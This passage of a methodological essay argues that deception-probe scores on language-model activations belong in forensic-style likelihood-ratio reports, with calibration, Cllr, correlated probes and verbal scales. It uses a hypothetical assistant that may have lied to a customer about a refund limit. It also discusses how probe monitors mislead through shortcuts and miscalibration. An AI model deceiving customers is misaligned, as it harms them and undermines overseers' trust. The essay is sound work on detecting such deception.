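The flag's LR of 73 is the average LR of the honest statements that the probe flags, and a few very high LRs pull that average up. A score exactly at the threshold has an LR of about 12, and a score of 3.5 has an LR of about 390. About 83% of the flagged honest statements have an LR below 73, so reporting only the flag overstates the evidence against most of them.

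The absence of a flag can also be misleading. Scores between 1.47 and 2.326 are below the threshold but more common among lies than among honest statements. If the refund sentence scored 2, the developer could truthfully say that the probe hadn't flagged it, although the score would be mild evidence of a lie.

The result depends heavily on both the honest statements and the lies the investigator collected. If honest errors about refunds average a score of 1 instead of 0, a score of 3.5 has an LR of about 20 against honest error, and a score at the threshold has an LR of only 2. If spontaneous lies average 1 instead of 2.945, a score of 3.5 also has an LR of about 20 against ordinary honest statements.

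### Why 0.97 is not a 97% chance of a lie

Moustafa and colleagues describe their baseline probe, a logistic regression, as modelling "the probability of deception". But its output has the training set's mix of lies and honest statements built into it. If q is the output and the model fits well, then

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln LR + ln(lies in training set / honest statements in training set)

Subtracting the last term removes the training set's prior odds and leaves the LR. With equal numbers of lies and honest statements, that term is zero, and an output of 0.97 corresponds to an LR of 0.97/0.03, or about 32. If 90% of the training examples were lies, the same output would correspond to an LR of 3.6. An LR of 32 raises a prior of 1 in 10 to 78% and a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 3.1%.

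Even the 32 is unreliable if it comes straight from the probe. A probe has thousands of weights, so it can often separate its training examples perfectly, and fitting then pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1. Researchers counter this with a penalty on large weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) set the penalty to 10 when rebuilding the 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. A different penalty would change how extreme the outputs are without changing the evidence in the activations. There is also no reason to expect a probe trained on single tokens to give correct probabilities for averages over whole sentences.

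The usual remedy is to calibrate the scores, which here means converting them into valid LRs. The investigator fits a second logistic regression to statements that the probe hasn't seen, with the score as its only input:

ln(odds of a lie in the calibration set) = a × s + b

The investigator then subtracts the log prior odds of the calibration set from b. Suppose the set contains 100 lies and 900 honest statements from the two-curve example. With enough data, the regression would give a = 2.945 and b = −6.534. The log prior odds are ln(100/900) = −2.197, and subtracting them changes b to −4.337, the same value as in the earlier formula.

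Other methods make fewer assumptions about the curves. Pool Adjacent Violators, which Vergeer also mentions, sorts the calibration statements by score and merges neighbouring groups until the share of lies never falls as the score rises. But it gives an infinite LR to any score above the highest honest one, because all the calibration statements in that range are lies.

### Testing the likelihood ratios

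If a system's likelihood ratios (LRs) are valid, a lie in the test set should be, for example, about 50 times as likely as an honest statement to get an LR of about 50. At most 1 in 50 honest statements can then get an LR of 50 or more. If more do, the system's LRs in that range are too high.

The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) summarizes how good a whole set of LRs is. For a test set with N_L lies and N_H honest statements,

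Cllr = ½ × [ (1/N_L) × Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRᵢ) + (1/N_H) × Σ log₂(1 + LRⱼ) ]

where the first sum runs over the lies and the second over the honest statements. An honest statement with an LR of 2 adds 1.6 to the second sum, and one with an LR of 100 adds 6.7, so the cost rises with the strength of the misleading evidence. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0. A system that gives every statement an LR of 1 provides no information and has a Cllr of 1. A value above 1 means that users would do better to ignore the system.

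In the two-curve example, LRs based on the exact scores have a Cllr of about 0.25. If the investigator records only whether each score was flagged, with an LR of 73 for a flag and 0.27 for no flag, the Cllr rises to about 0.51.

Cllr also reflects calibration errors, which AUROC does not. Suppose a bug squares every LR, so that 390 becomes about 150,000. The ranking of the statements hasn't changed, so AUROC stays at 0.98, but Cllr rises from 0.25 to 0.32. To separate poor calibration from poor discrimination, researchers recalibrate the test results with Pool Adjacent Violators. The Cllr that remains is due to poor discrimination, and the reduction, here 0.07, is due to poor calibration.

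There is no agreed value for a good Cllr. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated LR systems, 80 of which reported Cllr. Values were mostly below 0.4 for materials such as glass and paint and around 0.6 for signatures, but the reviewers found no clear pattern, partly because studies used different datasets. In one publication on face comparison, values ranged from 0.12 to 1.66 on proficiency tests from different years. A system for comparing Italian signatures separated genuine and forged signatures almost perfectly but gave badly wrong LRs. Its Cllr was 0.655, of which poor discrimination accounted for only 0.021.

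Cllr weights misleading evidence against honest statements and misleading evidence in favour of lies equally. Van Lierop and colleagues question whether this suits forensic work. It also hides how often a system makes a serious error. A Tippett plot shows this with two curves, one for known lies and one for known honest statements. The horizontal axis is the LR, usually on a logarithmic scale, and the height of each curve is the share of statements with an LR above that value. In the two-curve example, a reader could take these shares from the plot:

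| LR above | Share of lies | Share of honest statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 76% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 46% | 0.12% |

The right-hand column shows how often honest statements produce misleading evidence of each strength. The investigator in the refund dispute could tell the developer that about 1 in 800 honest statements would get an LR above 100, as long as the test statements resembled the disputed one.

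### A precedent in deepfake detection

Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with an AI classifier that detects synthetic speech. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, they trained five small models, each to recognize one flaw that speech synthesis can leave behind, such as an overly smooth spectrum. They trained each model on real recordings and copies to which they had added the flaw. They then calibrated each model's scores into log LRs and added the five log LRs together. The calibration method that uses two equally wide bell curves gave the best results.

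The best version had a Cllr of 0.638. At the threshold where its false positive and false negative rates were equal, both were about 20%, much worse than the best deepfake detectors. But its output shows how much each flaw contributed to the result, and it leaves the prior to whoever makes the decision.

The choice of calibration data mattered more than the amount. Negroni and colleagues tried four calibration sets. Only one, which pooled several kinds of fake from the same benchmark as the test recordings, gave a Cllr below 1. With that set, 50 fakes of each kind were enough for the best result. They also used the same calibration on newer recordings made outside the studio. There, the model for overly smooth speech gave slightly stronger evidence of fakery for real recordings than for fake ones, with average log LRs of 0.31 and 0.24.

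Negroni and colleagues also showed that calibration can't detect a shortcut. They added a sixth model that used only the length of silences, a known quirk of the benchmark. Adding it cut the equal error rate from about 20% to 12% and gave strong evidence against one synthesizer that the other models had barely detected. A probe that responds to an instruction to lie could likewise produce high LRs on a test of prompted lies, which would be valid for that test but useless for the refund dispute.

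Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no deception probe with calibrated LRs, though one may exist. Researchers typically report AUROC, balanced accuracy or the TPR at a fixed FPR. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) was the closest match found. It uses held-out data to convert a truth probe's scores into probabilities that a statement is true, false or neither. These are not LRs, and they concern truth rather than lying.

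The missing calibration step is technically simple. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, all linear, and logistic calibration would add only two parameters to each. Collecting lies and honest statements that resemble the case being assessed is the hard part.

### How large a likelihood ratio the data can support

Suppose the investigator has N independent honest statements, and none scores as high as the refund sentence. By the earlier sample-size formula, the share of all honest statements that score that high could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence, so a count of zero does not justify an infinite LR. With 300 statements, 3/N is 1%. If 73.2% of lies score that high, the data support an LR of only about 73. The LR that the data can support grows in proportion to N, so 3,000 statements could support an LR of about 730.

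Choosing a more extreme score doesn't remove the limit. Only 29% of lies in the two-curve example score 3.5 or more, so 300 honest statements that all score below 3.5 support an LR of about 29 for a score at least that high. The LR of 390 for a score of exactly 3.5 relies on the assumption that honest scores follow a bell curve beyond the range of the data.

Lund and Iyer reached this limit with simulated fingerprints in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). They compared 10,000 pairs of prints from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. The same-finger pairs scored up to 227, but no different-finger pair scored above 36. For scores of 37 and 38, Lund and Iyer could give only a lower bound for the likelihood ratio.

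Deception researchers can produce large samples too. Among the probes that von Klinski and colleagues compared, the largest training set has 129,776 responses. These come in truthful and dishonest versions, so about 65,000 should be truthful. A fresh set of 65,000 truthful responses could in principle support an LR of about 16,000. But the responses would have to be independent, and an investigator would struggle to collect that many honest errors about refunds.

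### Mistakes outside the probe

An honest statement can also get a high score because someone made a mistake. The investigator might replay the conversation through the wrong version of the model, leave out part of the assistant's instructions, or mix up two files. If m is the probability that such a mistake gives an honest statement a high score, the FPR of the whole investigation is

total FPR = FPR + m × (1 − FPR)

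The LR therefore can't exceed TPR/m, however good the probe is. Suppose a probe has a TPR of 73.2% and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, which gives an LR of 73,200. If mistakes of this kind affect 1 honest statement in 1,000, the LR falls to about 725.

The same limit applies to DNA evidence. An expert may report that only one person in a billion has the matching profile. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every 10,000 comparisons of different people, the LR is just under 10,000 rather than a billion. If a suspect found by a database search had prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the posterior odds would then be about 10 to 1.

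Juries have convicted innocent people because of such errors. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although 11 witnesses had placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA completely from the rapist's and misread the mixture as a match with Durham. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

A second investigator is more likely to find such a mistake by replaying the conversation from the original logs than by rescoring the stored activations. The rate of such mistakes is hard to measure, but an investigator who reports an LR in the thousands is implicitly claiming that it's very low.

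### Two probes on the same activations

Suppose a second probe also gives the refund sentence a score of 3.5, and that score also has an LR of 390. Multiplying the two LRs would give about 150,000, but this is valid only if the probes' scores are independent among lies and also independent among honest statements. Probes that read the same activations will rarely meet that condition, because whatever makes one score too high is likely to affect the other.

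*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) gives an example of such a shared influence. It averaged activations over a whole response and found that a few components dominated the result, the first of which tracked response length. An unusually long answer could therefore shift the scores of several probes at once.

If each probe's scores follow the two curves and the scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, the correct combination for two probes is

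ln(joint LR) = (ln LR₁ + ln LR₂) / (1 + ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Joint LR if both scores are 2.326 | Joint LR if both scores are 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150,000 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 2,900 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 760 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 540 |
| 1 | 12 | 390 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second probe roughly doubles the LR of 390 instead of multiplying it by 390.

More probes don't solve the problem. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction in the activations that encoded deception, removed it and looked for another. They found 20 directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. The scores from 100 such probes shouldn't be treated as 100 independent pieces of evidence, because they can be correlated even if the directions are at right angles to each other.

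For n equally correlated probes, the divisor in the formula becomes 1 + (n − 1)ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, 100 probes provide only as much evidence as 1.25 independent ones. If all 100 gave scores at the threshold, their joint LR would be about 23, whereas multiplying their separate LRs would give about 10^109. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about AI-generated scientific findings. Positive results that share a model or a shortcut are correlated, so the total evidence from them levels off as their number grows.

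Joint calibration takes the overlap into account. The investigator fits one logistic regression with both scores as inputs, again on statements that neither probe has seen, and subtracts the log prior odds of the calibration set:

ln LR = a₁ × s₁ + a₂ × s₂ + b

In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the regression would give each score a weight of about 1.64, compared with 2.945 for a probe used alone. Forensic researchers also combine different systems into a single likelihood ratio in other fields, as in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026).

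Adding log LRs can work better than learning how to weight them. Negroni and colleagues got a Cllr of 0.638 by adding their five log LRs and a worse 0.907 with a network that learned the weights. Their five models used different properties of speech, so treating them as independent was more reasonable than it would be for two probes on one layer. The network had also learned its weights from artificially altered recordings rather than real fakes, which may have contributed to its poor result.

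### Whether a likelihood ratio needs an interval

Suppose the probe flagged the refund sentence but none of 300 relevant honest statements, and its TPR is known to be 73.2%. Forensic statisticians disagree about what the investigator should report.

Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, argue for a single number. They regard a probability as a person's degree of belief given what that person knows. Someone unsure of the true FPR should average over its possible values, and the average already includes the uncertainty. With k false alarms among N honest statements, their approach gives

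FPR = (α + k) / (α + β + N)

where α and β describe the investigator's beliefs before seeing the data. (Their DNA formula also counts the suspect's own profile, which has no counterpart here.) Setting both to 1 treats every FPR as equally plausible beforehand. The estimated FPR is then 1/302, and the LR is about 221. Setting both to 0.5, another common choice, gives about 441.

In *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, Morrison and Enzinger (2016) argue that the LR has a true but unknown value. The practitioner estimates it from a sample, so they should report how precise the estimate is. Morrison and Enzinger reject the idea that the LR should express personal belief. If α and β are both 1, a 95% interval for the LR runs from about 60 to 8,700, though they accept that the choice of 95% is arbitrary.

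Taroni and colleagues object that nobody knows how to multiply prior odds by an interval. They also see no good reason to report only the lower end, since that means choosing a value of the FPR that the investigator considers unlikely. The earlier limit of 73 is a lower end of this kind. Their own position is not entirely consistent, because they deny that the LR corresponds to any real quantity but also write that its true value is unknown. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) disagrees with them about uncertainty but calls the LR framework the best method for evaluating forensic evidence, so the dispute is not simply between supporters of the LR and its critics.

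Taroni and colleagues are right about the arithmetic for someone who has to act on a single LR, because Bayes' rule needs the average FPR. But a single LR doesn't show how much one more false alarm would change it. An investigator with no false alarms among 300 honest statements and one with 99 among 30,000 would both report an LR of about 220. A false alarm on the next honest statement would halve the first investigator's LR to about 111 but barely change the second's. A reader needs at least the two counts, such as 0 and 300, to see the difference.

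Lund and Iyer object more broadly that the prior and the LR in Bayes' rule both belong to the person making the decision, so a juror has no obligation to adopt an expert's LR. They argue that an expert who offers one should show how much it changes under other reasonable assumptions. They propose arranging sets of assumptions from strict to loose and reporting the range of LRs possible under each set, which they call an uncertainty pyramid. In their example about broken glass, many differently shaped curves fitted the measurements, and the choice of curve could change the LR substantially.

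The two-curve example has the same weakness. Suppose honest scores follow a curve with heavier tails (a t distribution with five degrees of freedom), scaled so that 1% of them still exceed 2.326:

| Score | LR with a bell curve for honest scores | LR with heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 12 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 390 | 140 |
| 4 | 1,700 | 190 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 130 |

It would be hard to tell these curves apart using a sample of 300 honest statements, because we would expect fewer than one statement to score above 3.5 under either curve. Yet at a score of 5, the choice of curve changes the likelihood ratio by a factor of about 245. An interval that accounts only for sampling error within one model would not include this uncertainty about which curve is right.

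Defenders of the LR reply that no one asks courts to accept an expert's number without question, and that lawyers already examine the basis for such figures. The disagreement over subjective probability continues, and *In Defence of Subjectivity*, by Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, restates their case in response to a 2026 article. Whichever side is right, the refund investigator can avoid the worst errors by reporting the LR with the counts behind it, recalculating it with a heavier-tailed curve, and not claiming an LR of 32,000 from 300 honest statements.

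## Reporting a likelihood ratio in place of a verdict

Readers can misunderstand a correct likelihood ratio if the investigator words it badly. In *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, a primer for lawyers, Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) list five ways in which experts might report the same comparison between a suspect's shoe and a mark at a crime scene. An expert could write that the shoe matches the mark, could have made it, or can't be excluded as its source, but all of these might be equally true of thousands of other shoes. An expert could also write that the shoe very likely made the mark, but how likely that is depends on the other evidence in the case. A court learns how strong the comparison is only from the fifth wording, that the findings are about 2,000 times more likely if this shoe made the mark than if an unknown shoe did.

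### The European guideline

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), a group of about 60 laboratories, issued a guideline in 2015 for evaluative reports, which assess how strongly findings support one account of a case over another. Under the guideline, an expert should write such a report for a court when an authority or a party has asked the expert to examine some material and there are competing propositions against which to evaluate the findings.

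The refund dispute meets both conditions once someone commissions the investigator, because the customer alleges a lie and the developer alleges a mistake. A flag from a routine sweep usually does not, because nobody has yet explained the flagged sentence. In that case, ENFSI would expect either a technical report, which states the score and the threshold, or an investigative report, which lists possible explanations without weighing them.

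An evaluative report has to meet four requirements:

| Requirement | ENFSI's rule | In the refund dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Evaluate the findings under at least two competing propositions | Consider the developer's explanation as well as the customer's |
| Logic | Give the probability of the findings under each proposition, never the reverse | Do not report a probability that the assistant lied |
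| Robustness | Rely on knowledge and data that can withstand cross-examination | Test the probe on statements like the disputed one |
| Transparency | Show how the conclusion follows, in language that a wide audience can understand | Give the counts behind the likelihood ratio |

Under the requirement of logic, the expert assesses the findings, and the court decides between the propositions using all the evidence.

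The expert also has to list the background information used in the evaluation and warn that new information may change the result. If the developer first says that the assistant confused two versions of the terms and later says that the assistant guessed, the investigator needs a new likelihood ratio.

ENFSI wants experts to set the propositions and estimate the probability of each possible result before they examine anything, so that the results can't influence the estimates. If the results are already known, as in a DNA database search, another expert should make the estimates without seeing them, if possible. In the refund dispute, a colleague who hasn't seen the probe's score could choose the test statements.

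One of the guideline's worked examples shows how such estimates become a likelihood ratio. During a chase, police saw somebody throw an object out of a car. An officer later went back and found a bag of heroin, and the main DNA profile on it matched one of the car's occupants, Mr J. He said that the officer, who had arrested him before collecting the bag, must have transferred any DNA of his to it.

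The expert put the probability of finding such a profile at 0.3 if Mr J had handled the bag. On Mr J's own account, four things had to happen. His DNA had to reach the officer's hand (0.5), then the outside of the officer's fresh gloves (0.2), then the bag (0.01), and the person who really handled the bag had to leave no usable DNA (0.7). The likelihood ratio is therefore

LR = 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.7) = 429

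which the expert reported as about 400. The figure of 0.01 rests on little published data, and ENFSI advises experts to see what happens when they change such estimates. If it were 0.05, the LR would fall to 86.

### Putting the number into words

ENFSI allows experts to report the LR as a number, in words, or both. They must choose the words to fit the number and never the other way round. The guideline gives this scale as an example:

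| LR | Support for the first proposition over the alternative | Other wording: the findings are... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No help in deciding |
| 2–10 | Weak | Slightly more probable |
| 10–100 | Moderate | More probable |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | Much more probable |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong | Far more probable |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable |

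The example probe's LR of 73 counts as moderate support for a lie over an average honest statement. But the parties agree that the refund sentence was false, so an average honest statement is the wrong alternative. ENFSI warns experts against choosing propositions to make the LR as large as possible.

According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, the institute has used this approach in all its departments since 2010. Since November 2014 it has defined its verbal terms numerically, so that readers can look up what "much more probable" means.

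In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Guidance* (2026) ties the precision of the report to the quality of the data. With a large, relevant data set, the expert gives the LR to two significant figures, or one if it is below 10. With limited data that other experts can inspect, the expert gives only an order of magnitude and a verbal expression. An expert who relies on experience alone uses words and must say that other experts may disagree. The Regulator doubts that a single observation could support an LR above 1,000 without a relevant, high-quality data set.

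In the United States, SWGDAM (2025), a working group of DNA experts that advises the FBI, tells laboratories to report the likelihood ratio (LR) even when it is close to 1. They may report an LR of 1/100 or less simply as an exclusion. A verbal expression is optional and should not appear without the number.

An international standard, ISO 21043, also covers interpretation in its fourth part. The Regulator describes the guidance for England and Wales as broadly compatible with the standard, though more specific in places and with different wording for the verbal scale. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) counts the standard among many publications that recommend verbal expressions, alongside numbers or instead of them.

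The verbal scales differ. In *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) proposed another scale for their institute in Lausanne. The table applies four of the scales to three likelihood ratios from the refund example: 2.4 for a lie against an honest error, 73 for a lie against an average honest statement, and 390 for a score of exactly 3.5.

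| Scale | LR of 2.4 | LR of 73 | LR of 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFSI | Weak support | Moderate support | Moderately strong support |
| Marquis and colleagues | Weak or limited support | Moderate support | Strong support |
| SWGDAM | Limited support | Limited support | Moderate support |
| Forensic Science Regulator | No more probable | More probable | Much more probable |

A likelihood ratio of 73 is called "moderate" in Europe and "limited" in an American DNA report. "Much more probable" starts at 100 on the Regulator's scale and at 1,000 on ENFSI's. If a report gives only the words, the reader can't tell what the ratio was, and the Regulator forbids working back from a word to a number.

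### Source, activity and offence

Forensic scientists sort propositions into levels. Source-level propositions concern where a trace came from, activity-level propositions concern what somebody did, and offence-level propositions concern whether it was a crime. The levels carry over to a deception probe fairly well:

| Level | Forensic example | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The blood came from the suspect | The signal that the probe detects was present |
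| Activity | The suspect broke the window | The model asserted what it represented as false |
| Offence | The suspect is guilty of burglary | Someone is culpable for misleading the customer |

Evidence can strongly support a claim about whose DNA was found but give much weaker support to a claim about how it got there. Champod and colleagues describe a burglary in which somebody smashed a shop window with a hammer. Blood on the window frame gives an LR of more than a billion in favour of the claim that it came from the suspect rather than an unrelated person. DNA from the hammer's handle gives an LR of only about 400 in favour of the claim that the suspect handled the hammer, because somebody else could have carried his DNA there.

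ENFSI doesn't allow experts to use a lack of data on activities as a reason to report only at the source level. In its example of a sexual assault case, a suspect has the alleged victim's DNA on his hands and says that it came from ordinary social contact. Nobody disputes whose DNA it is, so a very large LR on that question would be irrelevant, and a court could easily mistake it for strong evidence of the assault.

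An investigator could make the same mistake by reporting how clearly the refund sentence's activations resemble the lies in the probe's training data. The developer may accept that resemblance; the dispute is about how often an honest error produces it. If the investigator has no data on that, they should say so in the report. The source level still matters if someone suspects that a faulty replay or an unusually long answer produced the score.

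At the offence level, the Forensic Science Regulator tells experts to leave legal conclusions to the court. A doctor can describe a wound but shouldn't call it a "wounding", which is a legal term. Likewise, the investigator can help establish whether the model represented the limit as 14 days, but not whether the company committed fraud or who should pay. The Regulator also asks for neutral language, such as "gripped" rather than "throttled". "Asserted what it represented as false" is clumsier than "lied to the customer", but it doesn't suggest a motive, which the probe can't measure.

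### When the propositions leave something out

The two propositions that a likelihood ratio compares can both be false. Mackor and Prakken's *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events* discusses a Dutch couple who had 56 collisions in car parks in 74 months. Prosecutors accused them of causing the collisions deliberately to defraud insurers. The couple said they were just bad drivers.

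An expert from the Netherlands Forensic Institute compared two propositions. The first was that the couple had a normal risk of accidents and that many of the collisions had a systematic cause. The second was that the couple had an extremely high risk of accidents and that all the collisions were accidental. The expert reported a likelihood ratio of more than 1 million in favour of the first.

Mackor and Prakken object that this pair leaves out other possibilities, such as normal drivers who had an extraordinary run of bad luck. The pair also leaves out bad drivers who staged some of their collisions. Even if a court knew the prior odds of the two propositions, it could not calculate the probability of guilt, because explanations missing from the report also have some probability.

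The LR also depended on an undisclosed assumption by the expert that, under the first proposition, the couple had caused exactly 56 collisions on purpose. That makes the evidence very probable under that proposition, but it also makes the proposition very improbable beforehand, since hardly any normal driver does such a thing. Two courts convicted the couple, who have appealed to the Supreme Court. Mackor and Prakken don't say that the verdict was wrong, since witnesses had also described a pattern that suggested intent.

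The refund dispute has a third explanation too. The customer says the assistant lied, and the developer says it confused two versions of the terms. But it may also have had no settled representation of the limit and guessed. Suppose the probe flags 73% of lies, 5% of confusions between versions and 30% of guesses, and that the other evidence makes a guess the most likely explanation. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 73%.)

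| Explanation | Probability before the flag | Share flagged | Probability after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 10% | 73% | 23% |
| Confusion between versions | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Guess | 80% | 30% | 75% |

A report that compared only the two sides' accounts would give an LR of 73/5, or about 15. This is correct, since the flag multiplies the odds of a lie relative to a confusion by that much. But a reader who assumed that these were the only possibilities, and equally likely beforehand, would put the probability that the assistant lied at 94%, when the correct figure is 23%.

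ENFSI accepts that propositions need not cover every possibility, as long as readers understand that the LR applies only to the two compared. Mackor and Prakken think experts should generally not report on pairs that leave possibilities out. That seems too strict for the refund dispute, where nobody can be sure they have listed every way a language model can go wrong. But the investigator should include the possibility that the model guessed, even if neither side has mentioned it.

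### Two reports on the refund sentence

A verdict on the refund sentence might read:

> The deception probe flagged the assistant's statement about refunds. The probe has a false positive rate of 1%. We therefore conclude with 99% confidence that the assistant lied to the customer to close the sale.

The 99% is the prosecutor's fallacy. The 1% comes from everyday chat, the verdict considers no innocent explanation, and the probe can't detect that the assistant wanted to close a sale. A report that follows the ENFSI guideline might read as follows, with invented counts that match the percentages above:

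> The customer and the developer asked us whether the model's activations help to show why the assistant gave a refund limit of 30 days instead of 14. We ran the probe on one sentence, which the customer had identified beforehand. Both parties agree that the sentence was false, and the logs show that the assistant had access to the current terms and to an older version that allowed 30 days. If any of this information changes, we will need to repeat the evaluation. We considered three explanations: (A) the model represented the limit as 14 days and wrote 30; (B) the model took the older terms to be current, as the developer says; and (C) the model had no settled representation of the limit and guessed. Neither party has suggested C, and there may be explanations we have not considered. We tested the probe on false statements about contract terms by the same version of the assistant, in simulated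 sales conversations about different contracts, and fixed the threshold before scoring them. The probe flagged 146 of 200 statements of type A, 20 of 400 of type B and 90 of 300 of type C. It also flagged the disputed sentence. A flag is about 15 times more probable under A than under B, and about twice as probable under A as under C, so it moderately supports A over B and weakly supports A over C. Sampling error in the false positive rate alone means the figure of 15 could be anywhere from about 10 to 24. We may also have mislabelled some test statements, and the lies we induced may differ from a spontaneous one. Other experts could reasonably reach quite different figures. Our results do not mean that the assistant probably lied, because that also depends on how probable each explanation is on the other evidence, which we have not assessed. We express no opinion on the assistant's motive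 or on anyone's responsibility.

The two-step wording of the support comes from Marquis and colleagues, who advise experts to say first which proposition the findings support and then how strongly, so that a word like "weak" can't obscure the direction. The last paragraph follows the Forensic Science Regulator, who recommends that evaluative reports include a standard warning against the prosecutor's fallacy.

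The second report uses the flag rather than the exact score, because an LR for the score would depend on an assumed curve.

The longer report is less satisfying because the customer doesn't learn from it whether the assistant lied. On the Regulator's scale, an LR of 2 means that the flag doesn't help to decide between a lie and a guess, and a developer would argue for the guess. But the report shows what further evidence would help, such as replays that test whether the model consistently gives 14 days when no sale is at stake.

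### Likelihood ratios without firm data

The best-known judicial objection to likelihood ratios comes from an English murder case, *R v T* (2010). An expert compared a footwear mark from the scene with the defendant's trainers. The expert calculated a likelihood ratio from rough figures for how common the sole pattern, size and wear were, but left the calculation out of the report. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and held that experts should not use such formulas without the kind of firm statistical basis that exists for DNA.

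Morrison and colleagues call the ruling an "infamous example" of courts misunderstanding likelihood ratios. Supporters of the method reply that an expert who says "moderate support" has to compare two probabilities, even without writing them down. Champod and colleagues say a probability can rest on experiments or experience instead of hard statistics, provided the expert explains the basis and doesn't make it look more scientific than it is.

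The court still had good reason to worry about invented precision. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting experts estimated how common certain features were and were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. An error of that size would matter little for a feature that 60% of people share, but it could make an LR badly wrong if the LR depends on a feature being rare. Keeping the calculation secret was also a fault, and both ENFSI and the Regulator now require experts to disclose the basis of their figures.

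A probe investigator has less excuse for guessing than a footwear examiner, because a language model can easily produce test statements. But if the investigator has tested the probe only on everyday chats, however many, the objection in *R v T* applies in full to any LR for the refund sentence. An honest investigator would then report the score and say that its strength as evidence is unknown.

### How lay readers use likelihood ratios

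Even a well-founded LR may not have the intended effect. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which researchers gave numerical LRs to lay people or legal professionals. Many of the studies asked participants for the odds of guilt before and after they read the evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the LR the participants in effect used.

The LR that participants used was nearly always too small. When they read that the evidence had an LR of 1 million, the median LR they used was often below ten. They also gave the same number less weight when it described a footwear mark than when it described DNA, so people's general opinion of probes may affect how they read a probe report.

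Readers may also fail to distinguish between moderate values. Comparing results across studies, Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may treat all LRs below some point between 100 and 450 as one level and all LRs above it as another. If so, the 2, 15 and 73 in the refund example would have about the same effect on readers. Few of the studies could test this hypothesis, because most used only one small and one large value.

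Readers can mistake weak support for a proposition for evidence against it. In one experiment, 64% of participants who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt treated it as evidence of innocence. That share was 32% among participants who also saw the whole verbal scale, and 13% among those who saw a number instead of words. SWGDAM has replaced "weak" with "limited" for this reason, although the experiment's wording contained both. SWGDAM also recommends adding a sentence to explain that limited support for one proposition is not support for the other.

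SWGDAM recommends printing the whole scale whenever a laboratory uses a verbal expression, but Marquis and colleagues advise against it because it encourages readers to compare the case with other cases. An LR of 10 looks weak next to "extremely strong", yet it can be enough to decide a case in which the prior odds are already high. The fall from 64% to 32% favours printing the scale if the report uses words, though giving the number worked even better.

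In some of the experiments, participants committed the prosecutor's fallacy more often when given numbers than when given words, though Morrison and colleagues suspect that the design of the questions caused this. Explaining what an LR means made little difference in a 2025 experiment with video testimony. Of the participants who heard an explanation, 13% gave an answer that matched the fallacy, compared with 17% of those who didn't. Only 3% of those who heard it and 0.7% of those who didn't updated their odds correctly. These figures exclude participants whose answers could have been either correct or fallacious. The warning in the sample report may therefore do less good than the Regulator hopes.

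Morrison and colleagues conclude that the existing studies don't show which way of presenting an LR is best. No format was consistently better, and none of the studies tested the wording "more probable if A were true than if B were true", which ENFSI and the Regulator both offer. They still favor LRs over verdicts, because they consider every other way of expressing the strength of evidence illogical.

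A likelihood ratio (LR) alone won't satisfy somebody who has to explain a finding to an angry customer. If readers treat an LR of 1 million as if it were less than ten, an investigator who reports it correctly may still leave them with the wrong belief. But anyone who trusts a verdict adopts the investigator's whole conclusion, including an assumption about the prior that the investigator may not have noticed making. A misread LR can at least be corrected later from the same report. The people who judge such disputes may also be specialists who see many probe reports and could learn to use them, unlike jurors, who may see an LR only once.

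### Verdicts with published error rates

Some people would prefer a plain verdict with the method's error rates. The investigator would report "flagged as deceptive" and add that the probe flags 73% of lies and 5% of confusions between contract versions. Anyone can check these rates by counting, without fitting curves to the scores. Researchers already publish probe results in this form, and readers don't have to learn a new concept.

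This proposal is close to an LR report, because the two error rates determine the LR of a flag, which is about 15 (73 divided by 5). The sample report above gives the same information with the division already done. The two approaches differ if the conclusion changes from "flagged" to "lied". Readers will then probably take the 5% as the chance that the verdict is wrong, which is the prosecutor's fallacy again.

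A yes-or-no conclusion also discards information. When experts use a threshold to decide whether two items match, a tiny difference in similarity can reverse the conclusion, which Morrison and colleagues describe as a "cliff-edge effect". In the two-curve example, scores of 2.32 and 2.33 fall on opposite sides of the threshold, although they are almost equally strong evidence.

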